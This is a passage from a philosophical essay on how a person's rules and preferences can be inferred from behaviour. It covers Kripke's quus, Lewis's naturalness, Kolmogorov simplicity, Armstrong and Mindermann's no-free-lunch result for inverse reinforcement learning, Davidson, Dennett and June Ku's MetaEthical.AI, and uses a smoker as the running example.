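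Millikan has a good reply to the charge that her theory reduces what people want to what helped their ancestors breed. She allows functions that are new, peculiar to one individual, and of no benefit to the species. In her view, ordinary human intentions are biological purposes, and experience helps determine what they are intentions to do. Someone who reads about diabetes and resolves to eat less sugar has acquired a purpose of their own, which needn't be a means to having more children. One could go further than Millikan and treat learning as a kind of selection in its own right. A habit that persists because of what it did for someone last year would then have a function that depends little on remote ancestors, and even the duplicate from the swamp could acquire such functions.

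But people can learn things they would rather not have learned. Someone who catches a stomach bug at a birthday party may be unable to face chocolate cake for years. Like the rat's aversion to soap, this aversion could have a function, even if the person wishes they could enjoy cake again. Millikan accepts that learned functions can do harm, giving the example of a rat that learns to avoid corn even though it will starve without it.

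The smoker has learned to reach for a cigarette and has also come to want to stop. Nicotine may act on the smoker as a pebble acts on a hoverfly that chases it, by setting off a healthy mechanism in a case where the response does no good. One might argue instead that nicotine jams the mechanism by which people learn from rewards, and that the craving therefore has no function, since Millikan's account covers only behaviour from systems that are not "broken or jammed". But if nicotine works like the pebble, the craving and the wish to quit both come from mechanisms that are working normally, and we can't decide which expresses the smoker's values by asking which is a malfunction.

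## Simplicity as the guide to the rule

Millikan assumed, without defending it, that the hoverfly's plain formula is more natural than the same formula with an untested exception. Many people similarly find quus contrived. If a person's answers fit both addition and quus, it seems obvious that they are following addition, because it is simpler. Simplicity might also help us identify mistakes. We could choose the simplest rule that roughly fits what a person does and count whatever doesn't fit as error. To make this precise, we need to say what makes one rule simpler than another.

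### Addition wins by default

David Lewis argued in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) that some properties are objectively more natural than others. Green things, for example, resemble one another more than "grue" things do, where "grue" is Nelson Goodman's word for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Lewis thought this difference in naturalness helps determine what people think and mean.

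Lewis began with what he called principles of fit. For example, if a state of someone's brain is an intention to raise a hand, it should typically cause the hand to go up. But one misinterpretation can make up for another. Two possible worlds might be alike in everything a person will ever observe or do, but in one of them everything the person doesn't observe is horrible. An interpretation has to say how likely the person thinks each world is and how much they value it. Lewis showed that we can give each world the other's probability and value without changing what the interpretation predicts the person will do. An interpretation on which the person wants everything out of sight to be horrible could therefore fit all their behaviour.

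Lewis therefore added principles of charity, which favour interpreting people as having beliefs and desires that are reasonable given the lives they have led. These principles also favour natural contents. For example, we should interpret someone as wanting a long life, rather than as wanting a long life unless they were born on a Monday, in which case they want a life that lasts an even number of weeks.

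Lewis thought that the naive answer to Kripke was correct. To add is to go on in the same way when the numbers get large, whereas to "quadd" is to start doing something different. Neither is as natural as having a certain electric charge, but quadding is "worse by a disjunction", because its definition has two cases. You could still mean quus if, for example, you decided to tease some philosophers by quadding from tomorrow, and told yourself so. Interpreting you as still adding would then fit badly. But it takes something special like this to mean quus rather than addition. Kripke's sceptic searched your mind and found nothing that favours addition over quus, and Lewis replied that in that case you mean addition by default.

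Lewis's view could also handle errors that someone makes every time. The no-carry rule's results depend on our writing numbers in base ten. If we used base eight, we would write 68 as 104 and 57 as 71. No column would need a carry, so a person who never carries would get the right answer, 175, which is 125 in base ten. Addition gives the same total for two heaps of pebbles however we write the numbers, which is a reason to think it more natural than the no-carry function. Lewis could therefore say that someone who always drops the carry means addition and gets it wrong.

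But Lewis would have to say how much misfit naturalness can outweigh, and he wrote only that there is "give and take" between naturalness and other considerations. If naturalness counts for very little, the person means the no-carry function after all. If it counts for too much, a tax clerk who charges one rate on low incomes and another on high ones might be following a single-rate rule and misapplying it to half the population. Naturalness doesn't help much with the smoker either. Wanting a cigarette and wanting to quit are both ordinary desires, and neither contains a strange exception. To choose between them, we would need Lewis's other principles of charity, which concern what it is reasonable to want.

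### The crystal

In his 1984 lecture, Kripke briefly considered the suggestion that he means multiplication because it is the simplest function that his answers approximate. According to Burgess, he replied that nobody had worked out the relevant measure of simplicity, and that any human measure would itself need interpreting. Suppose we have only ever compared the simplicity of familiar functions. A sceptic could say that by "simple" we meant "quimple", which ranks those functions as we do but puts quus ahead of addition. The quimplest rule that fits our answers would then be quus, so if we follow the quimplest rule, we have been quadding.

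Lewis's natural properties don't depend on any human measure, and Burgess compares them to the planes along which a crystal can split. Using a word is like tapping, not very accurately, on a small part of the crystal's surface. The taps don't trace a whole plane, but they are enough to make the crystal split along one, and that plane determines which further uses of the word are right. Burgess could respond to this picture only with the "incredulous stare" that Lewis said his metaphysics often met.

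The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* describes the objection that people who call some properties more natural than others are projecting their own concerns onto the world. If addition seems natural to us only because it is so useful, then its naturalness depends on us, and Kripke's worry returns.

Lewis used naturalness to explain both what the laws of nature are and why we may reasonably conclude that all emeralds are green but not that all emeralds are grue. Weatherson argues in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* that these tasks need different kinds of naturalness. Colours have little to do with the basic laws of physics, but we can easily generalise about them. Being an electron is a very natural property in physics, but it isn't clear that we could reasonably generalise about electrons without first knowing that the property is natural.

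On Weatherson's reading, meaning depends on the kind of naturalness that makes beliefs reasonable, and only because charitable interpretation involves treating people as reasonable. If so, the crystal is a misleading comparison, because it is a standard of good reasoning that would favour addition, and an observer who used that standard to interpret a brain would be adding something that physics doesn't supply.

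### Ten errors in a thousand sums

Computer scientists have an explicit measure of an object's simplicity, its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the object. In ordinary programming languages, quus needs a longer program than addition because it needs a special clause for large numbers.

The result depends on the language, however. In a language with a built-in symbol for quus and none for addition, quus would have the shorter program. For any two general-purpose languages, program lengths differ by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a description of one language in the other. Often we can collect enough data to make this amount unimportant. But more sums can't help us choose between addition and a rival that differs from it only for numbers nobody will ever reach, so in this case the choice of language always matters,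 and the sceptic can ask why we should use one in which addition is short.

Suppose we agree to use an ordinary language. A person does 1,000 sums and makes 10 mistakes, scattered without any pattern. We can describe their answers with a short program for addition plus a list of the exceptions. There are about 2.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> ways to choose 10 sums out of 1,000, so it takes about 78 bits to say where the errors fall:

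> log₂(1,000 choose 10) ≈ 77.8

(A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. We need some more bits to record what the wrong answers were.)

We can label those 78 bits "malfunction" and say that the person was adding and failed ten times. Or we can label them "rule" and say that the person never failed, but followed a rule that gives the sum except on those ten occasions. Apart from the label, both descriptions contain the same information and have the same length. So we can find the shortest total description without learning which behaviour belongs to the rule.

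Minimising the length of the rule alone would be worse, because the shortest rule might be "always say 0", which would make almost every answer a malfunction. A better proposal is to put something in the rule only if it shortens the description of the answers, and to count the patternless remainder as malfunction. The ten mistakes have no pattern, so putting them in the rule would not shorten the description, and we can call them slips. That agrees with common sense, but we had to add this principle ourselves.

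The same principle gives a more doubtful result for someone who never carries. If the sums use random two-digit numbers, about 45% need a carry from the units column, so the person will get about 450 of the 1,000 wrong. Listing the positions of those errors would take nearly 1,000 bits, but the clause "never carry" accounts for them all. According to the principle, this clause belongs in the rule, so the person made no errors. The total description may even be slightly shorter this way, because a program without a carrying step can be shorter than one with a carrying step and a fault that disables it.

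If we choose the rule by program length, a regular error therefore tends to become part of the rule, while if we choose by naturalness in Lewis's sense, it could still be an error. Compression, meaning how much an interpretation shortens the description of a brain, is only one of several criteria in June Ku's proposal.

### Planners and rewards

Some computer scientists try to infer what people want from what they do, a task known as inverse reinforcement learning. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked whether favouring simple explanations is enough to do this when people make mistakes.

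Armstrong and Mindermann define a person's policy as what that person would do in every situation. A reward function gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1 for how much the person wants it. A planner, which contains all of the person's rationality, biases and limitations, turns a reward function into a policy. A planner-reward pair is compatible with a person's behaviour if the planner turns that reward into that person's policy. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so watching the person for longer would not help.

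They prove in Theorem 1 that every reward function is compatible with every policy. The proof takes one line. For any policy, some planner ignores the reward and always produces that policy. So if we assume nothing about how people plan, we can't use their behaviour to rule out any account of what they want.

This could matter a great deal for a machine meant to help people. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Tom Everitt and his colleagues that, whatever the machine does, there is some reward function under which its shortfall from the best possible result is at least half the largest shortfall any policy could have under any reward function. The machine cannot rule out that reward function by observing the human's behaviour.

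We might expect simplicity to exclude the silly planners. But consider a smoker who buys cigarettes on mornings with a craving and walks past the shop on other mornings. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three "degenerate" pairs that would fit this or any other policy:

| Planner | Reward | What it implies about the smoker |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and always produces the smoker's policy | 0 for everything | Wants nothing |
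| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for what the smoker would do, 0 for anything else | Wants to do exactly what they do, and is perfectly rational |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for what the smoker would do, 0 for anything else | Is against everything they do, and is perfectly irrational |

For example, on a morning with a craving, the second pair assigns a reward of 1 to buying and 0 to walking past, so its planner buys. The third pair assigns −1 to buying and 0 to walking past, and its planner also buys, because it picks the option with the lower reward.

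These degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as the simplest pair compatible with the smoker's policy. Applying the simplest pair's planner to its reward gives us that policy. We can then put the policy inside a planner that ignores rewards, or turn it into a reward function that gives 1 for following it. Each of these steps takes very little code in an ordinary programming language.

The remaining construction is more troubling, because it can start from a sensible account of the smoker. Suppose the smoker wants to quit but gives in to cravings. Walking past has a reward of 1, buying has a reward of −1, and their planner picks the better action except on mornings with a craving, when it picks the worse one. Reversing both the rewards and the planner gives a smoker who wants to smoke but acts on that desire only when they have a craving. Buying now has a reward of 1, walking past has a reward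 of −1, and the planner picks the worse action except on mornings with a craving. The smoker still buys on exactly the same mornings. The two accounts are about the same length, but someone who wanted to help the smoker would have to do opposite things depending on which was true.

### What is proved and what is argued

Theorem 1 doesn't depend on any measure of simplicity, but the results about simple pairs depend on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language "c-reasonable" if converting a pair into one of the degenerate pairs, or into its negative, adds at most c bits, and "reasonable" if c seems intuitively small. They acknowledge that someone could invent a language in which the program "0" produces the right pair and every other pair needs an enormously long program. No generally accepted method rules out such languages.

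The size of c matters too. Under a common way of turning simplicity into probability, each additional bit halves the probability of an explanation. If the reversed account were ten bits longer than the original, it would be about a thousand times less probable, and simplicity would distinguish the two. But in the smoker's case we only swapped "better" and "worse" and changed the signs, so a slight change of language could make either account the shorter one.

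Armstrong and Mindermann also considered other measures. We could penalise programs that take a long time to run, but the planner that ignores rewards isn't slow, and they found a way to speed up the other degenerate pairs. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three pairs in the table, but we could build another degenerate pair whose planner ignores the reward in some situations and uses a reward for following the policy in the rest.

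They also argue that a reasonable pair, meaning one that agrees with human judgments about rationality, is more complex than the degenerate pairs, though they call this a conjecture. One argument is that a reasonable pair has to include a lot of information about biases. For example, Dan Ariely and his colleagues found that the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A reasonable pair must include the strength of this effect and the reason it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

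Another argument is that people disagree about which behaviour is irrational. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky reported that people disagreed about the rational choice in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles. Some changed their minds when the researchers argued for one of the answers. To specify a reasonable pair, we may therefore have to say whose judgment of rationality we are using and when we asked them. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one.

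One critic objected that these arguments show only that a reasonable pair is complex. It could be very complex and still be the simplest way to generate human behaviour, with the degenerate pairs slightly longer. The critic also thought that the same argument would count against Occam's razor in physics, since we could divide the history of the universe into initial conditions that contain everything that ever happens and laws that do nothing. Yet nobody concludes from this that the razor is useless in physics.

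Armstrong replied that physicists are trying to predict what happens, and Occam's razor is just as useful for predicting what people do. Dividing behaviour into wants and failures of planning is a step beyond prediction. He compared the two kinds of pair to compressed files. A file containing two largely independent pictures has to be larger than a file containing only the first. The second picture represents the information about biases. There is no known way to derive that information from behaviour, and he took this as evidence that there is no simple way.

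The critic seems right that this leaves the conjecture unproved, since there might be a simple derivation that nobody has found. But the problem of the reversed pair doesn't depend on the conjecture, because the reversed pair is almost as simple as the reasonable pair even if the reasonable pair is the simplest of all. The critic answered that we can add a double negation to any scientific theory, and Occam's razor still works because the altered theory is always a little longer. This is a good reply when the two theories agree about everything we care about, as they usually do in physics, but the two accounts of the smoker disagree about whether to hand over a cigarette.

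Armstrong conceded that a couple of bits of information would exclude the three degenerate pairs. But he expected other bad pairs to take their place, and thought that excluding all of those would amount to specifying the right pair by hand. He and Mindermann call the information we would need "normative assumptions". They infer that people share some of these assumptions, because people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational.

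### Looking inside Alice

All these results concern an observer who knows only how a person behaves. An observer who could examine the person's brain would have more evidence, and Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in an appendix. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, which he can beat only if he holds the two missing tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice could fold, but she calls, so the better hand will win the money.

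Alice may want money and be judging her chances from the cards. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and infer from his confidence that he has the tens. Her call fits both explanations. But suppose we could read the program she uses to decide. It might estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if the chance is above one half. Or it might estimate her chance from Bob's behaviour and call if the chance is below one half. We would then seem to know whether she wanted to win money or to let Bob win.

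This works only if the number in the program is her estimate of her chance of winning. Suppose that in the second version we rename it "chance that Bob has the better hand". The program now calls when Bob seems unlikely to have the better hand, and the number is low because he is betting confidently. The program's steps are the same, but now Alice wants money after all and thinks that confident players are bluffing. The parts of a brain aren't labelled, so an observer would have to justify using one name instead of the other.

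In a later post, *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong distinguished "black-box" knowledge of what an agent does in every situation, "white-box" knowledge of the algorithm inside it, and "structured white-box" knowledge of which parts of that algorithm are beliefs, preferences and so on. He thought simplicity was very effective for choosing among the many algorithms that produce the same behaviour, but he did not think it could determine how to label their parts.

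In a diagram of an agent, for example, we can swap the labels "beliefs" and "preferences" and leave the arrows unchanged. We can also shrink both to little more than wires and call everything else the action selector. This second description is even simpler, because we no longer have to say where the boundaries are, and it is roughly the planner that ignores rewards.

Armstrong's remedy was to add assumptions about preferences, such as that they usually change more slowly than beliefs and that sudden changes in them tend to accompany personal crises. He hoped a few such assumptions might be enough to identify a person's preferences, but acknowledged that beliefs, preferences and biases could be too entangled for this to work.

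One reader asked what would happen if no part of the algorithm corresponded to preferences, which might instead be something an onlooker calculates from many parts. Armstrong agreed that preferences are a way of interpreting an agent, but thought they could turn out to be a natural one. Another reader thought simplicity could be more useful. When two hockey teams change ends after the first period, every player starts skating and shooting in the opposite direction. We can describe this briefly if we have already separated what the teams are trying to do from how they play. Otherwise, we have to describe every change separately. Armstrong answered that people find such divisions easy because they are used to thinking about minds, and that we would have to find out whether the divisions are also simple for a machine that isn't.

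The hockey example gives us good reason to expect that a short description of a person will sometimes contain a separate part for goals. But a craving can also explain many changes in behaviour at once. A smoker with a craving looks for coins, walks a different way to work and snaps at people who get in the way. A short description might well treat the craving as a separate part of the smoker, but we would still have to decide whether that part is a preference or an interference. Whether knowing the mechanism in more detail can justify either label depends partly on what counts as a correct mapping from a network of neurons to an algorithm.

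### Fitting the wrong model

In practice, researchers who infer preferences choose a model of human error and hope that it is close enough. Many assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose better actions more often and make mistakes at random. This works for a smoker who buys one packet by mistake in a year. But if the smoker buys a packet on most mornings, random error can't plausibly explain it, and researchers using this model will infer that the smoker wants to smoke. As Armstrong and Mindermann note, Owain Evans and his colleagues instead modelled people as having particular biases, such as giving too much weight to the near future, and inferred a person's biases and preferences together.

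*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares this research with similar work in economics. In both fields, behaviour alone does not determine what people want, what they believe and how much they care about the future. If a researcher makes a wrong assumption about one of these, the model may fit the behaviour perfectly and still give the wrong rewards.

Suppose a cigarette gives a smoker 12 units of pleasure now and harms their health later. The smoker may put the harm at 45 units but count later harm at a fifth of its value, which makes it 9 units today. Or they may put the harm at 10 units and count nine-tenths of it, which also makes it 9. Either way, they buy the cigarette. A researcher who assumes that people care almost as much about the future as the present will conclude that the smoker puts the harm at 10 units, even if the true figure is 45.

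A wrong model can still make some correct predictions. If a higher price cut the pleasure by 5 units, the smoker would stop buying under both descriptions, since 7 is less than 9. But if the harm came immediately, a smoker who put it at 45 units would stop and one who put it at 10 would carry on. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports earlier work that found that important classes of predictions like these are safe even when we can't recover the rewards, while others, including predictions about people's welfare, can depend on the assumptions.

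*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) applies the same thinking to an agent's beliefs about how the world works. It examines what the agent might do in new situations given all the sets of beliefs that fit its behaviour, instead of looking for a single set. This helps someone who wants to know whether an agent is predictable, but it doesn't identify which of the predicted actions would be mistakes.

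We could also act cautiously when we aren't sure what someone wants. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) collect all the reward functions that fit the evidence and look for the choice with the best worst case. This is sensible if the remaining reward functions are fairly similar. But if we assume nothing about the smoker's planner, Theorem 1 implies that every reward function remains possible, including some for which giving them a cigarette is terrible and others for which refusing is just as bad. Caution can't help us choose until we assume something about how the smoker goes wrong.

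*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) takes the opposite approach and tests ways to make people fit the model. In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, people train a machine by saying which of two pieces of behaviour they prefer. Some models assume that people prefer the behaviour that collects more reward along the way, while others assume that they prefer the behaviour that departs less from the best available course of action. The experiments gave people extra information, trained them to judge in one of these ways, or changed the question. The results suggest that the wrong model isn't always harmful. When people had learned to judge by departures from the best course, reward functions learned by assuming that they added up rewards could still lead to good behaviour.

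Training people in this way makes sense when we already know the goal of the task they are judging, because we can check whether their answers lead a machine to that goal. We have no such check for the smoker. If we taught the smoker to judge each morning by its pleasures, their answers might fit our model better, but we might also have changed what they want.

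## Rational interpretation as the guide to the rule

Lewis thought we should interpret people as having beliefs and desires that make sense for someone in their position, and naturalness was only one part of this. Several philosophers have built whole theories on the demand that people make sense, holding that the right account of what someone means, believes and wants is the one that makes them largely rational while still fitting the facts. This would exclude at least one account of the smoker that simplicity did not, in which the planner always picks the worst option. That account fits every purchase, but nobody could make sense of a person who worked like that.

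### Making sense of a stranger

Davidson asked how we could understand a speaker whose language we don't know at all. What people say depends on both what their words mean and what they believe, and at the start we know neither. In *Belief and the basis of meaning*, Davidson (1974) concluded that we have to work out both together, and he took decision theory as his model. Someone's choice between bets also depends on two unknowns, how likely they think each outcome is and how much they want it.

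Davidson proposed that we start by observing which of two sentences a speaker would rather have true, which he thought we could do before understanding either one. He hoped to use the pattern of these preferences to identify the speaker's expression for "not both", which logicians can use to define "and", "or" and "not". We would then apply his principle of charity by assigning meanings so that as many as possible of the sentences the speaker accepts are true.

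Davidson accepted that people make mistakes, but he thought we could identify a mistake only against a background of agreement. In another essay from 1974, he imagined that you and a companion watch a ketch sail past, and your companion admires the "yawl". Both boats have two masts, but in different positions, so your companion may have misjudged where a mast stands. But if they had a clear view, they more probably use "yawl" differently from you and have made no mistake about the boat. We face the same choice with the person who says that 68 plus 57 is 115. If they agree with us about counted heaps, change in shops and people's ages, taking "plus" to mean addition makes most of what they say true, and 115 is then an error.

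Daniel Dennett argued that you can predict a chess computer's next move without studying its circuits, by assuming that it wants to win and working out the best move. He called this the intentional stance, and he thought that a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict it in this way. The method breaks down when the system makes a mistake. Dennett discussed a boy who sells lemonade at 12 cents a glass, takes a quarter and gives 11 cents in change. The boy might believe that 25 minus 12 is 11, or he might have miscounted his coins or forgotten the price. Dennett thought there might be no exact answer about what the boy believes, because we attribute beliefs by assuming rationality, and here the boy has fallen short of it. To explain the mistake, we have to consider how the boy's mind is built. Dennett can call the wrong change an error, but his explanation of it relies on an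 account of how the boy's mind is supposed to work, which is what Kripke said we lack.

In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), Lewis imagined that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and have to work out what he believes and desires. *Radical Misinterpretation* (Elliott 2023) explains the two principles that Lewis used. According to the Rationalisation Principle, Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. If his arm goes up, he should have beliefs and desires that make raising it a good thing to do. According to the Principle of Charity, Karl should have roughly the beliefs that we would have reached from his experiences, and basic desires that aren't too different from ours. If no interpretation satisfies both principles perfectly, the correct one is the best compromise. If several are equally good, there is no fact about which of them is right.

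### How much sense people make

If we always look for good reasons, we may explain real mistakes away. We could interpret a gambler who bets on red because black has come up five times as someone who just likes betting on red after five blacks, and the person who said 115 as someone who wants whatever number the no-carry rule gives.

Elliott argues that Lewis never told us to make people as rational as possible. Lewis thought that our everyday understanding of one another, which philosophers call folk psychology, is a theory of "imperfect, near-enough rationality". It predicts that people will mostly make sense but will also take short cuts, since ideal reasoning would require enormous memory and calculation. An interpretation on which the gambler never goes wrong would therefore fit folk psychology badly. Lewis recognised two ways of being less than ideally rational. A person's beliefs and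 desires may work as folk psychology expects, which includes some muddle, or they may work abnormally.

Lewis also came to think that his 1974 paper focused too much on Karl alone. On his considered view, a state of Karl's brain is a desire for fame if it is the kind of state that typically makes human beings pursue fame. Karl could be in that state even if nothing in his own behaviour suggested it. This gives Lewis a further way to treat regular errors as errors. If someone who always drops the carry is in the brain state that leads most people to give the sum, they are trying to add, however consistently they fail. But we would need a way to match states between brains, and years of adding without carrying may have made this person's brain unusual in the places we want to compare. An error that nearly everybody makes is also harder to recognise this way, because it is part of what the state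 typically does.

### What preferences leave open

Decision theory seems to offer a more exact method. If a person's preferences satisfy certain conditions, the person provably chooses as if maximising expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. This result, called a representation theorem, gives us probabilities that we can treat as the person's beliefs and values that we can treat as their desires. Davidson and Lewis both admired the theorem that Ethan Bolker proved for Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory.

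In *Radical interpretation and decision theory*, Hattiangadi and Stefánsson (2021) argue that no existing theorem would enable an interpreter who knew all the physical facts to discover what an agent, Karla, believes. They assume that there is a fact about what she believes. They therefore set aside views like Dennett's, which they read as saying that we project beliefs onto a physical system. In Jeffrey's theory, Karla's preferences determine only the product of how probable she thinks something is and how much she values it, and many different pairs of probabilities and values have the same product.

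Suppose, for example, that a smoker is waiting for the result of a scan, which could be clear, inconclusive or bad. These two interpretations, with invented numbers, fit the same preferences:

| Result | Probability (first) | Value (first) | Probability (second) | Value (second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 24% | 2 | 48% | 1 |
| Inconclusive | 28% | 0 | 28% | 0 |
| Bad | 48% | −1 | 24% | −2 |

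On the first interpretation, the smoker half expects bad news but would take it fairly calmly, while on the second they think it much less likely but dread it. In every row, probability times value is the same on both interpretations. Jeffrey's theory values a vaguer piece of news, such as "it isn't bad", at the probability-weighted average of the values of the results it leaves open, which is about 0.92 on the first interpretation (0.48 ÷ 0.52) and 0.63 on the second (0.48 ÷ 0.76). On both, the smoker would rather hear this than that the scan was inconclusive, but would prefer to hear that it was clear. Every other piece of news that we could make from the three results also has the same rank on both interpretations. Yet the smoker thinks an inconclusive result more likely than a clear one on the first interpretation, and less likely on the second.

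Hattiangadi and Stefánsson use a different example. Karla may be more confident of snow in Copenhagen and a successful career than of snow in London and a successful career. An interpreter who relies on Jeffrey's theory can't tell which of these combinations she thinks more likely.

Other theorems avoid this problem by requiring more of Karla. Leonard Savage's requires her to have preferences about acts that would have the same result whatever happened. Even a weakened version needs an act with the same consequence whether a meteorite kills everybody soon or humanity survives for another 200,000 years. Nobody could perform such an act, so no choice could reveal what Karla thinks of it. James Joyce's solution adds facts about which things she believes more strongly, but those are among the facts the interpreter was trying to discover. Richard Bradley adds preferences between conditional statements,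 such as "if it's chicken, there will be white wine" and "if it's beef, there will be beer". We can offer Karla a choice between chicken with wine and beef with beer, but no choice of meals would show which conditional she would rather learn was true.

Elliott replies that Lewis never claimed that preferences alone determine beliefs and desires, since Lewis also considered how a person would behave if their evidence had been different. Karl may count as afraid of clowns because he would run from one, even if he never meets one. The second interpretation makes better sense of the smoker if they have read that most scans of this kind are clear. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson had objected that we can't ask what beliefs would be reasonable for someone until we know what evidence they have and what they believed beforehand. Elliott thinks we can work out experiences, beliefs, desires and options together,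 because each restricts what the others could be.

Elliott is probably right that the results about preferences don't refute Lewis. But they show how heavily Lewis must rely on his other principles, which he only sketched. He conjectured that at most one interpretation could perfectly satisfy both principles, but he gave no proof. His principles about what people can reasonably want exclude very little in the smoker's case. Lewis thought a basic craving for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible, but it is easy to understand craving a cigarette or wanting to quit smoking.

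Perhaps some questions about what people want have no answer. Davidson compared different interpretations of the same person to the Fahrenheit and Centigrade scales, which describe the same temperatures with different numbers. That comparison doesn't fit our two interpretations, because they disagree about which result the smoker thinks more likely, whereas the two scales always agree about which of two days was hotter. Lewis thought that any remaining indeterminacy would reflect real indeterminacy in the person, as in "the confused desires of the compulsive thief". That may be true of the smoker too, but knowing it would not tell anyone whether to hand over a cigarette.

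### June Ku's MetaEthical.AI

Davidson, Dennett and Lewis described in general terms how to interpret people. June Ku, a philosopher and programmer, tried to specify a method exactly enough to write it as a computer program. She wanted to give an AI an ethical goal based on what people value. Ku says her approach combines Chalmers's account of when a physical system implements a computation with Dennett's intentional stance.

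The program takes as input a complete causal model of the world and the adult human brains in it, and it assumes unlimited computing power. It measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute exactly. Ku thinks the program could in principle run if an approximation replaced this measure, though it would still take an absurdly long time. Assuming a complete model and unlimited computing power is useful here because any difficulty that remains concerns the interpretation itself, rather than missing information about the brain or a lack of time.

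Ku's summary, *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* (2019), explains how the program would choose a decision algorithm for a brain. The algorithm has to have the right mathematical form, and there has to be a map that translates states of the brain into states of the algorithm, such as beliefs and preferences. We can test this map by two routes. We can let the brain move to its next state and then translate the result, or we can translate the brain's present state and then let the algorithm take its next step. Both routes must always lead to the same place. If *b* is a brain state, *T* takes the brain to its next state, *D* does the same for the algorithm, and *m* is the map, then:

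> m(T(b)) = D(m(b))

In mathematical terms, such a map commutes with the transitions. Many pairs of map and algorithm will pass this test, so the program chooses the pair that does best on four further criteria. The algorithm should compress the brain's causal workings. It should be probabilistically coherent, so that the beliefs it attributes obey the laws of probability and are consistent about what causes what. It should be instrumentally rational, choosing effective means to the ends it attributes. Finally, it should be ambitious, explaining as much as possible. Otherwise, an interpretation could look perfectly rational by explaining one sensible habit and ignoring everything else the person does.

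Ku distinguishes the desires that the program finds in this way from the person's final values. People also make higher-order decisions about what to value and how to decide, such as resolving to stop caring what the neighbours think. The program works out what the person would value if they made these decisions better by their own standards. Ku first tried to extract those standards from the brain and apply them directly, but came to think the brain was too messy for this. The later version simulates every way the person might continue from now on and combines the values of the resulting people, much as a parliament combines its members' votes. A continuation counts for more if it is likely, if it satisfies the person's higher-order standards well, and if it hasn't changed their values for unrelated reasons, such as noise, bias or mere association.

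This is a possible answer to Richard's worry that a person's values might depend on the order in which they hear corrections. Ku doesn't have to choose an order, because the program evaluates every order and combines the results. If one version of the smoker ends up hating cigarettes and another despises caution, both count toward the combined result. That result doesn't depend on which friend the smoker met first, though it may be a compromise that neither version would accept.

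### The dropped carry

Suppose a person adds correctly 999 times, then drops a carry and says 115 instead of 125. Ku's map has to commute every time, so if the algorithm covers spoken answers, it must produce 115 when the brain does. Unlike the strict reading of implementation, on which nobody ever makes a mistake, Ku can describe the mistake inside the algorithm. Just before the person writes the last digits, the brain might enter a state that the map translates as the belief that there is nothing to carry. Given this belief, it is rational to write 11 in front of the 5. The belief itself is not rational, because the person has just worked out that 8 and 7 make 15. This brief incoherence in the algorithm is the error, and it slightly lowers the algorithm's score.

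Alternatively, the map could leave the lapse out, treating it as noise that happened to the brain rather than as part of deciding. This would make the map more coherent but less ambitious. Whether to leave the lapse out therefore depends on how much weight each criterion has, but for a single slip the choice makes little difference, since the person was adding either way.

Rational interpretation matters more for someone who never carries, because the program has to explain the whole brain and not only the sums. This person may also count coins, share out sweets and expect the number they write down to match the number of pebbles in two heaps. If so, one desire, to find the total, and one false belief, that the no-carry rule gives it, explain both their sums and their expectations. If we considered only their sums, the best interpretation would be that they want the answers the no-carry rule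 gives, since the description is short and they get what they want every time. To keep that interpretation for the whole brain, we would have to add a separate desire that operates only when they do sums on paper.

Rational interpretation can therefore identify a regular error that Warren's dispositional account would have to call correct, because it considers how the sums fit into the rest of the person's life. But the interpretation that finds the error is somewhat less coherent, since it attributes conflicting beliefs to the person, who expects 125 when counting and 115 when writing. The rival interpretation needs an extra desire, which makes it somewhat less compressed. If the person rarely compares written sums with piles of objects, the two interpretations may be closely matched, and the choice between them will depend on how the program weighs coherence against compression.

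The demand for rationality doesn't help decide which rule a person follows for numbers so large that nobody will ever reach them. Someone who wanted to "nultiply" would be just as coherent as someone who wanted to multiply, and just as good at getting what they wanted. Ku therefore has to rely on compression, which depends on the choice of programming language.

### The cigarette

Ku's distinction between levels of value adds a third interpretation of the smoker to the two we started with:

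| What the smoker wants | The purchases | The talk of quitting |
|---|---|---|
| To smoke, and to please people who disapprove | Rational | Insincere |
| To quit, more than to smoke | Mostly irrational | Sincere |
| To smoke, but also to stop wanting to | Rational | Sincere, but with little effect |

The choice between the first two depends on how we weigh fit against rationality. Suppose the first leaves 100 of the smoker's actions unexplained, such as throwing away half-full packets when nobody is watching, and makes 10 actions irrational. The second leaves 20 unexplained but makes 60 irrational. If an irrational action counts as much against an interpretation as an unexplained one, the second is better, with a penalty of 80 against 110. If an irrational action counts twice as much, the first is better, with a penalty of 120 against 140. The smoker's brain is the same in both calculations.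 Ku's summary lists the criteria without giving their weights, and anyone who supplied weights would have to justify them.

The third interpretation seems the most promising. It explains the purchases without implying that the smoker is lying, and on Ku's theory it would probably favour quitting. If the desire to smoke conflicts with the smoker's standards for deciding what to value, the continuations in which they lose that desire will satisfy those standards better and count for more.

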